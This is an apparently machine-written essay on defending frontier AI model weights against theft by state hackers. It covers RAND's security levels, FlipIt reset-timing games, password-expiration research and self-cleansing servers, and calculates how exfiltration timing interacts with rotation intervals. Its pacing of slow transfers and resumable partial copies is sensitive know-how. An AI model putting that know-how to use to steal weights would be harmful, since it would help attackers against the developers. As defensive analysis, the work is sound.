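# Rotating credentials and endpoints to protect frontier model weights: what moving-target defence can and cannot do

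## How model weights are stolen and what rotation is meant to prevent

In computer security, rotation means replacing something an attacker may have stolen or studied with a new version and disabling the old one. Companies most often rotate credentials, the secrets that prove identity to a system, such as passwords, tokens, certificates and signing keys. They can also rotate endpoints (here, the network addresses or URLs where a service accepts connections), rebuild whole servers, or rewrite stored data in a different form. An organisation that keeps doing this, whether or not it suspects an intruder, is practising moving-target defence. It hopes that an intruder's knowledge will be outdated, and their access cut off, before either becomes useful.

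A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Exfiltration means copying data out of a protected system without permission. Once a thief has exfiltrated a full set of weights, changing passwords cannot recover them, so timing matters more than it does for a hijacked email account, which the owner can at least lock again.

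There is no public case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model (a model at or near the limit of current capability). The available evidence on how state hackers would respond to rotation comes from their behaviour inside other networks, about which a good deal is public.

### The weights and their copies

The US research organisation RAND interviewed about thirty people from AI companies, the security industry and government for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report argues for concentrating on the weights, rather than on code or training data, mostly because of cost. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief also needs the architecture, which is how the model's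 layers fit together, but many engineers know it and an outsider might infer it from the weights. The developer's restrictions and monitoring no longer apply once the model is on the thief's own machines.

RAND described frontier models in 2024 as reaching terabytes in size and expected them to grow. A trillion weights at two bytes each, for example, fill two terabytes. But a thief may settle for a smaller version. Models still perform decently with four bits per weight, which would shrink the two-terabyte file to 500 gigabytes. In models that send each input through only some of their parts, RAND thought a quarter of the weights might already carry dangerous capabilities. It advised defenders to plan as though the useful portion were at least ten times smaller than the file on disk.

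To sell access to a model, a company has to keep the weights on machines that are in use. Training clusters hold the weights in memory and save snapshots to storage. Researchers load them for experiments. Inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, also need copies, and some customers run a model on their own premises. RAND counts five environments that need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service and customers' premises. RAND also expects stray copies at a company with only basic security, because a researcher may copy the weights to a convenient server and nobody keeps track.

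Encryption protects the weights in storage, but a server has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Some machines and some people therefore have valid permission to read the weights at any moment, and a thief needs to gain the same access.

### A theft over a network, step by step

*A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019) divides long intrusions into five phases: reconnaissance, establishing a foothold, moving sideways through the network, exfiltration, and whatever the attackers do after that. A foothold is anything that lets an intruder keep or regain access, such as a stolen password or hidden software. The theft of model weights roughly follows the same sequence.

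Attackers may get in by sending an employee a convincing email, exploiting a flaw in software that the company has not updated, or using a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. In 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme and not a crime, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Harjas's *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (2026) reports that the researchers took control of two employee accounts. An employee account does not usually give direct access to the weights, but it is where a theft would begin.

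Next the intruders collect credentials that give them more access. Computers keep passwords and tokens in memory, and freely available tools can extract them. RAND describes a break-in at the Sands casino company in which intruders breached a poorly protected test server, found a senior systems engineer's credentials there, and used them to compromise the rest of the network. Careful intruders also set up other ways to keep their access at this stage. The person who phished an Uber employee in 2022 used the stolen login to reach the company's security console and ran code on more machines from there, which gave them ways to stay in the network without the original login.

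The attackers use those credentials to move towards a server that can read the weights. How far they must go depends on how tightly the company restricts access. RAND recommends that a company trying to stop organised criminals let at most 20 people copy the weights and at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. At a company with looser controls, the attackers may need only the credentials of any one of several hundred researchers.

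The attacker then copies the weights, which looks like any other authorised read on the server, and sends them out. The size of the weights helps the defender at this stage, since terabytes take time to move and RAND notes that large files are easier to monitor. But Sengupta and colleagues point out that most intrusion-detection systems filter incoming traffic and neglect outgoing traffic, so exfiltration often goes unnoticed. The transfer time depends on the connection speed and on any outbound cap, a hard limit on how much data can leave per unit of time. Attackers tend to keep their access afterwards, which for an AI company would put the next model at risk as well.

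The whole stay, from first entry to removal, is the intruder's dwell time. Rotation can shorten it, and it bears differently on each step:

| Step | What rotation can interrupt |
|---|---|
| Getting in | A stolen password stops working and an old map of the network goes out of date. An unknown software flaw remains open. |
| Gaining credentials | Stolen credentials expire, and the attacker has to steal new ones. |
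| Reaching a server that can read the weights | Fresh credentials end the attacker's sessions. Rebuilding the server removes software hidden on it. |
| Copying | The copy stops midway if the attacker's access depended on what changed. |
| Sending out | The transfer stops in the same way. Data that has already left is gone. |

Several ways to steal the weights do not follow this sequence. RAND lists 38 attack methods in nine categories, including physical break-ins, tampering with hardware before delivery, and recruiting staff. RAND's experts scored how likely each kind of attack was to succeed against an average technology company with only ordinary security, and the score for bribery by the most capable states corresponds to a chance above 80 percent. Rotation does not stop a bribed employee, who receives each new password until the company withdraws that person's access.

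### Moving-target defence and its three requirements

The addresses, software and accounts on an ordinary network change little from month to month, so a patient attacker can study them, plan an attack and choose when to carry it out. Sengupta and colleagues describe moving-target defence as an attempt to remove that advantage by constantly shifting the system between configurations, so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date. They sort published schemes by what moves, when and how.

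In moving-target defence, the defender replaces part of the system, such as an address, a password, a piece of software or a machine. A bank does this when it cancels a lost card and issues one with a new number, while the account stays the same.

A defender can rotate credentials or endpoints on a schedule or in response to a trigger, just as an office might change its door code on the first of every month or whenever somebody leaves the company. The time between one rotation and the next is the reset interval.

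How a moving-target defence moves depends on the rule that selects its next configuration. Someone who has to change a password and turns "Spring2026" into "Summer2026" has followed the schedule but gained very little, whereas a password manager that picks twenty random characters uses a better rule. Sengupta and colleagues insist that the rule must be hard to predict, because an attacker with time will eventually work out any fixed pattern and prepare for the next move. Much of the research on these rules borrows from game theory, which analyses the defender's choice and the attacker's response together.

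Rotating credentials and endpoints therefore does not guarantee protection by itself. *On the Challenges of Effective Movement* (Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues, 2014) groups the weaknesses of existing moving-target techniques under three headings, which can also serve as requirements. Coverage means that the rotation changes everything the attack depends on, unpredictability means that the attacker cannot guess the new values, and timeliness means that the change comes before the attack finishes.

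Rotation must be unpredictable, timely and complete in its coverage, and a failure in any one of these is enough to let a theft through. If a company gives an important account a new random password every hour, the rotation is unpredictable, and it is timely for a transfer lasting days. But it fails on coverage if the intruder has hidden software on the server where the account logs in, because the software captures each new password as it arrives. If the company instead finds and replaces everything the intruder touched, but does so a week after the last of the weights were sent out, coverage is complete but the rotation is too late to prevent the theft.

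Of the three, coverage looks the hardest to achieve against a skilled intruder, because the defender has to replace footholds it may not know exist. Passwords and keys are relatively easy to make unpredictable, since a computer can generate them at random. Endpoints are harder because legitimate users must be able to find the new address, and an intruder posing as one of them can find it too. Timeliness depends as much on the size of the file and the speed of the connection as on the reset interval.

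Apart from the three requirements, the benefit of rotation depends on the return time, which is how long an attacker needs to regain access after a rotation. A perfect reset on Monday achieves little if the same attackers can return on Tuesday through the same unpatched flaw. The interaction between reset interval and return time has its own mathematical treatment.

### The attacker: RAND's five levels

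Whether a rotation is good enough depends on the attacker. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest kind of operation that a system at each level could be expected to stop. It also roughly described the attacker's resources for each level.

| Level | Operations it should mostly stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
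| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

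The table lists insiders at SL3 alongside criminals who have far more money and skill. RAND groups the two because defending against either costs about the same.

The SL5 attacker matters most for frontier weights, and its headcount understates its capability. Such a state also has access and equipment built up over decades, legal cover, and the ability to intercept communications. It can spread the cost of developing tools over many operations. RAND argues that an attacker with 50 zero-days is a different kind of problem from an attacker with two, because 50 are enough to overcome monitoring software and modest layers of defence. An SL5 attacker can therefore return soon after a rotation, since a new password blocks only one way in and the attacker may have others that rotation doesn't affect. Even the leading states run only a handful of SL5 operations at a time, whereas the top cyber powers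 can each mount an SL4-type operation more than 100 times a year.

RAND did not believe that anyone could reach SL5 in 2024. Its experts also disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper rows of the table are therefore best read as estimates.

### Credential lifetimes and patient intruders

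RAND's benchmarks, its lists of measures for each security level, include lifetimes for several kinds of credential. At SL2, staff should change their passwords every several months. Anyone who works with the weights, or with code that can read them, must also confirm their identity with a physical security key, either for every action or whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last confirmation. At SL3, nobody has persistent access, and permissions lapse unless someone renews them. At SL4, passwords and keys must be random and long enough that guessing them is hopeless.

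A three-month password lasts about 130,000 times as long as a 60-second confirmation. The short confirmation is useful against a thief who has stolen a login and tries to use it from elsewhere, because the thief lacks the physical key. It is less useful against an intruder who already controls the employee's computer and can wait for the employee to confirm. RAND cites a similar case, the breach of the password-storage company LastPass, in which attackers installed software on an employee's home computer to record typing and used the captured password to reach sensitive material.

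Advanced persistent threats (APTs) are well-funded groups, often state-backed, that settle into a network for the long term. According to RAND, "Most APTs persist for years before discovery." An intruder who stays for two years in a company that changes passwords quarterly is there for eight changes, and must either steal each new password or soon stop needing one.

RAND supports this remark only indirectly, by citing its own 2017 study of zero-days, which found a median of five years between an exploit developer's discovery of a flaw and its detection by an outside party. That figure measures the lifetime of a flaw, not dwell time, although a long-lived flaw makes a long stay easier. On the other hand, many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the known cases probably underrepresent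 the most patient and careful intruders.

RAND calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others have failed. Rotation could be at most one of the eight layers at SL5, and only if it worked against an attacker who had already defeated the other seven.

### Where the leading companies stood in December 2026

In early December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. Retelling the report in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) writes that the two companies' safeguards may well hold against cybercriminals but could fall short against skilled hackers working for a foreign government. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both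 companies' practices, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter for the rating, so outsiders cannot check how the reviewers reached it or which measures they found missing. The rating is consistent with Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026, which, according to Mehta, acknowledged that the company's security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

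If the rating is right, reaching SL5 would mean going from a defence against ten people with $1 million to a defence against 1,000 people with $1 billion, in RAND's terms. To close that gap, Rosen suggested isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow model development. Her suggestions, as Mehta reports them, do not include faster rotation. Rotation disrupts researchers less than isolation does, which explains some of its appeal, but it still has to work against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

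The sequence of a theft suggests that rotation stops the theft of weights only if it removes every foothold before the copy is complete and the attackers cannot soon return. If one foothold survives, the copying continues through it. If the attackers are back within a day, they still have whatever they took before the reset and can carry on from there, so the rotation has delayed them by only a day. This prediction would be wrong if, in real intrusions, state hackers had regularly come away with nothing after rotations that missed one of their footholds or left them an easy way back in.

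## FlipIt: a game about when to reset a stolen credential

An organisation that rotates its credentials has to choose how often to reset them without knowing whether anyone has stolen the current one. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) devised *FlipIt*, a game between a defender and an attacker, to study that choice. Three of the four researchers worked at the laboratory of RSA, a security company that had itself suffered a break-in, reportedly by attackers who wanted to reach the customers relying on its login tokens.

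The players compete for a single resource, which could be a password, a signing key, a server or a whole network. Each player has a button that takes control of the resource, whoever held it before. After each press, a light shows the player whether control changed hands. Neither player can see the other's presses, so the only way to find out who holds the resource is to press the button. A player's score is the time spent in control minus a penalty for each press.

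If the resource is a password, the attacker moves by stealing it and the defender moves by resetting it. The attacker learns more, because anyone holding a stolen password can check whether it still works by trying to log in, while a defender who resets a password does not find out whether anyone had the old one.

### Resets at regular intervals

Suppose both players move at regular intervals and start at a random moment, so that neither can predict the other. The defender resets a₀ times a day, and the attacker steals the credential at a slower rate, a₁ times a day. The time between resets is 1/a₀ days, and the chance that a theft falls within any one of these intervals is a₁/a₀. When one does, it is equally likely to come early or late, so on average the attacker keeps control for half of the interval. The attacker's share of the time is therefore

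a₁/a₀ × 1/2 = a₁/(2a₀)

With a reset every 10 days and a theft every 40 days, for example, the attacker has control for one eighth of the time.

Each theft gives the attacker control for half a reset interval on average. The game measures the cost of a theft in time, so a cost of 10 days means that the attacker would give up 10 days of control to avoid it. A theft therefore loses more than it gains when the reset interval is less than twice the cost. If a theft costs 10 days, a defender who resets slightly more often than every 20 days gives the attacker no reason to play. Stealing more often does not help, because the extra thefts overlap with control that the attacker already has.

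The defender loses something with each reset too. Suppose each reset loses the defender the equivalent of one day of control, and each theft loses the attacker the equivalent of ten. In equilibrium, where neither player would want to change schedule alone, the defender resets every 20 days, and the attacker steals once every 200 days and has control 5 percent of the time. If the defender can announce a slightly faster schedule in advance and keep to it, the attacker drops out. If the two losses are swapped, the equilibrium gives the attacker control 95 percent of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise defenders to reduce the loss from each reset, and they saw most promise in virtual machines, which a company can easily rebuild from a clean copy.

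### When the attacker can see the resets

The 20-day threshold depends on the attacker not knowing when the resets happen. Van Dijk and colleagues think it's realistic to assume attackers do know, since they can keep trying a stolen password and note when it fails. An attacker who knows the schedule can steal each new credential immediately after the reset and keep it for the whole interval instead of half. If a theft is worthwhile only when it gives more than 10 days of control, the attacker then gains at any interval longer than 10 days. A company that resets every 15 days would think it was safe because of the 20-day threshold, but an attacker who knew the schedule would have control almost all the time.

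Random timing removes this advantage if the time since the last reset gives no clue about when the next one will come. If such random resets average 15 days apart, the formulas in *FlipIt* show that the attacker does best by stealing the credential about every 34 days, which yields control 39 percent of the time. That is much less than almost all of the time, but still a lot. Random timing does not make slow resets safe, because the attacker gives up only when the resets average 10 days or less apart. In simulations, van Dijk and colleagues improved on purely random timing by adding a fixed wait after each reset, which raised the defender's score by 15 to 140 percent.

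### Attacks that take time

Pressing the button in FlipIt takes effect instantly, but a real attacker needs time to get in. In *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense*, Li and Zheng (2019) gave each attack a random duration that depends on the system's current configuration. Their attacker notices every change at once, guesses the new configuration and starts again. The attacker gains the time left before the next change, but only if the guess is right and the attack succeeds before then. For example, suppose the system changes every seven days, and an attack takes two days half the time and ten days the other half. An attacker who always guesses correctly gains five days in half the intervals and nothing in the rest, which averages two and a half days per interval.

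The defender in this model chooses both the next configuration and how long the current period lasts, and has reason to move less often when attacks are slow or moves are expensive. Li and Zheng call a simple periodic schedule "far from satisfactory". In their simulations, variable schedules cost the defender less than two fixed-interval alternatives, and the difference grew with the number of configurations. However, they drew the costs and attack times at random, so the results are weak evidence of how large the benefit would be in a real network.

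In a later version, *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense*, Li, Shen and Zheng (2020) modelled a web service that could switch between two programming languages and two databases, using attack times estimated from scores in the US National Vulnerability Database. As they raised the penalty for switching, the best interval between switches lengthened until it reached the maximum they allowed. Ballot, Malvone and colleagues (2022) write in *Reasoning about Moving Target Defense in Attack Modeling Formalisms* that how often to move has still received less study than what to move, and that frequent changes can disrupt the service for its users.

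Other researchers have divided the resource into several parts. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes one such game, FlipThem, which has two versions. The attacker must take every resource in the first version but only one in the second. The second is closer to an AI company where several hundred researchers can read the weights, because resetting one researcher's credentials does little if the attacker can use somebody else's.

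### A weight file has to be stolen only once

All of these games reward the attacker for time in control. That suits a spy who wants to read a ministry's email every day, since each day without access means missed email. Van Dijk and colleagues apply the whole-network version of FlipIt only to attackers who want lasting control, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission". Stealing a model is a one-time mission. Thirty days of access may be enough to take the entire model, even though control for only 8 percent of the year looks like a good result for the defender.

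FlipIt also does not model partial theft. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends the game to insiders, restates the rule that the resource "cannot be partially controlled". But attackers can steal a weight file in pieces. If they have sent out 40 percent of it when a reset shuts them out, they keep that part and can resume from the same place when they return, as long as the company has not changed the file.

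A rough calculation fits this case better. Suppose that the attackers need a certain number of days of access to send everything out (the transfer time), that every reset shuts them out completely, and that they always need the same return time to get back in. Each interval then leaves them the reset interval minus the return time for copying. That is the gain per interval in Li and Zheng's model when the attack time is fixed and the attacker always guesses correctly. Dividing the transfer time by it gives the number of intervals the attackers need, and multiplying by the length of an interval gives the total:

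total time = transfer time × reset interval / (reset interval − return time)

In this example, the transfer takes 30 days and the attackers need 2 days to get back in after each reset. Both numbers are only illustrations, since the first depends largely on how tightly the company limits outgoing data and the second on the attackers' speed. The theft takes about 31 days on average with a reset every 90 days, 42 days with a reset every 7 days, and 90 days with a reset every 3 days. With a reset every 2 days, the attackers get back in just as the next reset shuts them out, so they never finish.

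Moving from quarterly to weekly resets therefore takes 13 times as many resets to delay the theft by 11 days. Most of the benefit comes when the interval is only slightly longer than the return time. If the attackers can return in two hours instead of two days, even daily resets stretch a 30-day transfer to only about 33 days.

If the attackers had to start again after every reset, they would need 32 days without interruption, two to get in and 30 to copy, and a monthly reset would stop them. Because they can keep partial copies and resume, the company has to reset every two days to stop them. If a tenth of the file is enough, as RAND advised defenders to assume, the transfer takes three days and the attackers can finish within a single seven-day interval.

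### Each return is a chance to catch the intruder

Delay is not the only effect of a reset. It also forces the attackers to break in again, and they might make a mistake or set off an alarm each time. Suppose that every entry carries a 5 percent risk of detection, and that detection ends the theft for good. The chance of success is then 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each entry. For the same 30-day transfer and 2-day return:

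| Reset interval | Copying time per interval | Total time | Entries needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 88 days | About 31 days | 1 | 95% |
| 30 days | 28 days | About 32 days | 2 | 90% |
| 7 days | 5 days | 42 days | 6 | 74% |
| 4 days | 2 days | 60 days | 15 | 46% |
| 3 days | 1 day | 90 days | 30 | 21% |
| 2 days | None | Never finishes | – | 0% |

On these numbers, resets do more by exposing the attackers to detection than by slowing them down. A weekly reset delays the theft by less than two weeks but cuts the chance of success from 95 to 74 percent. This effect depends heavily on the company's ability to notice a break-in. If the risk of detection per entry is 1 percent instead of 5, the attackers can enter 30 times and still succeed 74 percent of the time.

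The weakest assumption is probably that the risks are independent, so that the attackers are as likely to be caught on the thirtieth entry as on the first. If instead one company in twenty would catch them immediately and the other nineteen would never notice, the risk at the first entry is still 5 percent, but later entries add nothing to it. The attackers then succeed 95 percent of the time at any interval longer than two days. The real risk is presumably somewhere between these two cases, since a method that went unnoticed last week has a good chance of going unnoticed this week.

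The table also holds only if attackers do not get faster with practice. By their third or fourth return they know the network and may have prepared several ways in. If they cut their return time to one day, they can copy for two days of each three-day interval, and the theft takes 45 days and 15 entries instead of 90 days and 30. Defenders can lengthen the return time by closing the hole that the attackers used last time, if they have found it.

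The two-day interval is also less safe than it looks, because real return times vary. If the attackers need one day to get back in on half of their attempts and three days on the other half, the average is still two days. But with a reset every two days, they get one day of copying in half of the intervals and finish in about 120 days.

An attacker could still give up because of the cost, as in FlipIt, but for a one-time theft the attacker weighs the total cost of all the entries against the value of the whole model. At an assumed $1 million per entry, 30 entries would cost $30 million. That is three times the budget of RAND's SL4 attacker, but a top-priority state operation would have little reason to stop, because it is only 3 percent of the SL5 budget and far less than Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train.

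### Passwords that people choose

In the game as described so far, every reset works. Van Dijk and colleagues also mention versions in which a move succeeds only with some probability, and one in which patching a machine does not remove an attacker who used a zero-day, so the defender has to reinstall the software. The best measurements of how often resets fail are for ordinary passwords.

The University of North Carolina used to make its staff and students change their passwords every three months. For *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) obtained 51,141 passwords from 10,374 closed accounts there, which the university had stored in scrambled form. They recovered 31,075 with guessing software, which gave them usable password histories for 7,752 accounts. For each account they took one old password, picked a later one at random, and tested whether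 a program could turn the first into the second through small edits, such as capitalising a letter, raising a number by one, replacing an "s" with a dollar sign, or moving a block of digits from the end to the beginning. They used four fifths of the accounts to work out which edits to try first and tested that order on the remaining fifth.

The program found the later password in 41 percent of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. Among people who had made edits of this kind before, it found 63 percent. These figures apply to an attacker who can make unlimited guesses, for example against a stolen file that the new password unlocks. An attacker guessing on a live login page gets only a few attempts before the system locks the account, but the program still broke 17 percent of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average.

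Zhang and colleagues could study only accounts for which they had recovered at least one password, so their sample may lean towards people who choose weak ones. But even if the program had failed on every account they left out, it would still have succeeded on about 31 percent of the total. Strong passwords did not reliably help. The program succeeded on 54 percent of the fifth of accounts with the weakest passwords, 22 percent of the next fifth, and 40 percent of the fifth with the strongest. One explanation the researchers offer is that people who have put effort into inventing a good password do not want to do it again.

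Suppose that the attackers in the earlier calculation depend on one employee's password and can guess its replacement 17 percent of the time. When they guess correctly, the reset does not delay them. With a reset every three days, the theft then takes about 67 days instead of 90. With a reset every two days, which would otherwise stop them completely, they finish in about six months.

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, forbid organisations to require routine password changes. An earlier edition only advised against requiring them. Organisations must still force a change when they have evidence that someone has compromised a password. RAND's SL2 benchmark, published in 2024, calls for routine changes.

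The rule makes sense for most organisations, but it suits a company worried about attacks by states less well, because a careful intruder tries to leave no evidence of compromise and the stolen password might keep working for years. Changing passwords every 90 days would not help much either, even if every new password were unguessable, because that interval leaves enough time for the whole 30-day transfer.

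### Credentials that machines generate

NIST's ban covers only passwords. The same guidelines give other secrets short lifetimes, including the session secret, which a server issues after a login so that the user does not have to prove their identity with every click. At the strictest of NIST's three levels, users must log in again at least every 12 hours, and NIST recommends ending the session after 15 minutes without activity.

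Computers can replace such secrets quickly because nobody has to remember them. A program can pick each new token at random instead of slightly editing the old one, so an attacker who has the old token is no closer to guessing the new one. Replacing a token also takes no one's time, and a defender who can move this easily has the advantage in FlipIt. An AI company could reasonably rotate its servers' tokens every hour while leaving its employees' passwords alone.

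Software hidden on a server that uses a token can still capture each replacement, just as it can with passwords. NIST's strictest level requires a key that cannot leave its hardware, so an intruder cannot take the key away, but software on the same machine may still be able to use it there. In either case the attackers' return time is close to zero, so the formula gives a total time equal to the transfer time, however often the company resets.

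## Self-cleansing servers: rebuilding machines every few minutes

Rebuilding a server from a clean copy might remove an intruder who has hidden software on it, which changing the server's credentials does not do. In the early 2000s, Yih Huang and Arun Sood of George Mason University designed Self-Cleansing Intrusion Tolerance (SCIT), a system that rebuilds servers continually.

Intrusion tolerance means accepting that some attackers will get in and trying to limit what they can do. SCIT takes each server offline after a fixed period and wipes it, whether or not anything seems wrong. *SCIT Based Moving Target Defense Reduces and Shifts Attack Surface* (Nagarajan and Sood, 2014) cites a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that intruders stayed for more than 34 days on average before anyone discovered them. SCIT would remove the same intruders from a server within minutes or hours.

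Sood also argued that intruders steal less data when they have less time on a server. He said in a university press release, *New intrusion tolerance software fortifies server security* (2008), that thieves send data out slowly because detection systems notice a sudden surge. Each rebuild interrupts the transfer. If he is right, SCIT should suit model weights well, because they take a long time to send.

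### The cycle

SCIT runs several copies of a server as virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. Ward, Gomez and colleagues (2018), in *Survey of Cyber Moving Targets*, describe four states that each copy passes through:

1. **Active.** The server is online and handles users' requests.
2. **Grace period.** It accepts no new requests but finishes those it already has.
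3. **Inactive.** It goes offline, and the system restores it from a clean copy.
4. **Live spare.** It waits, clean, for its next turn online.

A load balancer passes each request to an active server, so users should not notice the changes. A separate shared memory keeps short-term data that the next server will need, such as the contents of a shopping basket.

A controller decides when each server changes state. Huang and Sood call it an arbitration mechanism in their patent, *Self-cleansing system* (2009). An intruder who reached the controller could stop the rotation, so internet-facing servers must not be able to reach it. In *Incorruptible system self-cleansing for intrusion tolerance* (2006), Huang, Arsenault and Sood proposed simple hardware to protect the process.

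The time a server spends online between rebuilds is its exposure time, which is SCIT's version of the reset interval. Shortening it takes more spare machines:

spare servers = online servers × rebuild time / exposure time

In Sood's standard example, five servers are online and three are offline. If each stays online for 60 seconds, a rebuild can take at most 36 seconds. To halve the exposure time, the operator needs either six offline servers or rebuilds that take at most 18 seconds.

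### What the tests measured

Self-cleansing seems to slow ordinary websites only a little. Bangalore and Sood (2009), in *Securing web servers using self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT)*, cut a web server's exposure from several months to less than a minute with little increase in response time under load. Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor that helped fund the research, attacked several SCIT servers. Its testers found that SCIT prevented lasting damage and that performance fell slightly as exposure time got shorter, according to Sood (2010) in *Security Architectures in the Evolving Enterprise*. The tests were also meant to show whether SCIT limits exfiltration, but Sood's summary gives no figure for how much data the testers took.

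Nagarajan and Sood measured the attacker's delay more directly. They used ready-made tools to break into a server running Apache Tomcat, a common program for web applications. Swapping in a clean server took 44 seconds. If the swap came while the attacker was guessing passwords, the attacker had to find the new server and start guessing again, which added 166 seconds. But an attacker who had already guessed the password would not have to guess it again, because a server restored from the same copy normally accepts the same password.

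Nagarajan and Sood also counted the running programs, open network ports and other components that an attacker might use. A clean server had 1,537, rising to 1,565 after four hours of ordinary use and 1,699 after 32 days. They ran the test on a Windows Vista laptop and counted every component equally, so it mostly shows that clutter builds up on a server and that a rebuild removes it.

*n-m-Variant Systems* (2019) tested a different design, which reduced performance far more. Its prototype sent each web request to several servers and refreshed half of them every time. It handled a measured 65 percent less traffic at a setting calculated to resist attack for 108 seconds, and 83 percent less at one calculated to resist for 12 days.

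None of these experiments timed the theft of a large file, with or without rebuilds.

### The estimated reduction in loss

The claim that SCIT reduces losses comes from a model in *Proactively Managing Security Risk* (Verma, Huang and Sood, 2007). The model starts from a standard formula, in which the expected loss per year is the value of an asset times the fraction lost in a break-in times the number of break-ins per year. If a break-in every two years destroys 40 percent of a $1 million asset, the expected loss is $200,000 a year.

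They then reduced the fraction lost according to the exposure time, using an S-shaped curve on which an intruder does little damage at first, then a lot, then less as little remains to take. They estimated that a data centre with 50 servers would save about $1 million, or half its expected losses. But they assumed the curve and did not fit it to real break-ins, so the estimate depends on whether the curve is right. Mir, Kim and Haqiq (2015), in *Security modeling and analysis of a self-cleansing intrusion tolerance technique*, later modelled SCIT's availability, cost and time to security failure, also without observing real attackers.

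The curve is plausible for an intruder who must spend the first few minutes exploring. It is a poor fit for the theft of a weight file, because a thief can keep the pieces taken during many short stays.

### Returning through the same flaw

Thomas Ptacek, of the security firm Matasano, objected to SCIT when Sood was preparing to sell it. He told Dark Reading (*New Intrusion Tolerance Technology Treats Attacks as Inevitable*) that he could not see how swapping one vulnerable server for another would reduce the exposure, and that attacks take milliseconds, not days. Sood replied that SCIT is an extra layer, used alongside firewalls and detection systems, that disrupts attacks and contains the damage.

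How much Ptacek's objection matters depends on how quickly a thief can get back in after a rebuild. Suppose a thief sends out a compressed 500-gigabyte copy of a model at one megabyte per second to avoid attention. Without rebuilds, the transfer takes 5.8 days. If the company rebuilds the server every minute and the thief needs 166 seconds to get back in, the thief never sends anything. If an automated attack gets back in within five seconds, the thief can copy for 55 seconds of every minute and finishes in 6.3 days, so about 9,000 rebuilds delay the theft by half a day.

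The rebuilds force the thief to break in about 9,000 times. Even a one-in-10,000 risk of detection at each entry would cut the thief's chance of success to 40 percent if the risks were independent. But they are hardly independent when the thief repeats the same automated attack on identical servers.

Having several servers online helps the attacker. Ward and colleagues of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory point out that an intruder can move to another server before the current one goes offline. The servers are identical, so the same attack works on all of them.

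Nagarajan and Sood addressed this by alternating between two versions of an online pet shop, one built on the Apache web server and the other on Nginx, so that an attack on one might fail on the other. An attacker who knows a flaw only in Apache then has half as much time for copying. But a company that had used only Apache would also become exposed to any flaws in Nginx. Okhravi, Hobson and colleagues (2014) note in *Finding Focus in the Blur of Moving-Target Techniques* that variety helps when the attacker must control every version of a system, and can hurt when a short time on any one of them is enough. Stealing weights is closer to the second situation, since every inference server holds the same file.

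### What survives a rebuild

Users' work has to continue from one server to the next, and an intruder may be able to continue with it, for example through SCIT's shared memory. Ward and colleagues found that this memory had no protection of its own, so an attacker on one server could quickly change data that the next server would read. Okhravi and colleagues describe the general difficulty as carrying over enough data for the system to be useful, but not so much that the attacker comes with it.

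Long sessions are another problem, because a server cannot go offline without interrupting any task it is running. Sood (2008), in *Intrusion Tolerance*, recommended SCIT for websites and login services but considered it a poor fit for streaming media and virtual private networks. A chatbot's short answer would fit into a cycle of a few minutes, but an AI agent that works for several hours would need either a longer exposure time or a way to save its progress and resume on another server.

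Rebuilding also fails if attackers alter the clean copy, because every rebuild then reinstalls their software. Sood's own advice on recovering from a break-in was not to trust even the latest backup. Rebuilding a virtual machine also leaves the layers beneath it unchanged, including the software that runs the virtual machines, where state hackers have hidden for more than a year. Ward and colleagues note that even if a system starts each session from a read-only disk, an attacker can survive by rewriting the firmware, the low-level software stored in the hardware.

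They concluded that SCIT "provides little protection at a large cost" and does not protect against data leakage, though they accepted that it makes it harder for an attacker to maintain a lasting presence. They examined the design but ran no experiment. Bangalore and Sood's load tests suggest that the overhead is modest for a simple website, but the conclusion about protection is harder to dismiss because it depends only on the servers being identical and the attacks being fast.

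### Rebuilding servers that hold model weights

An inference server has to load the weights before it can answer anyone. At a little over three gigabytes per second, a two-terabyte model takes ten minutes. Taking that as the whole rebuild time, the formula for spare servers gives:

| Exposure time | Spare servers per 100 online | Weights loaded per online server per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,000 | 2,880 terabytes |
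| 10 minutes | 100 | 288 terabytes |
| 1 hour | 17 | 48 terabytes |
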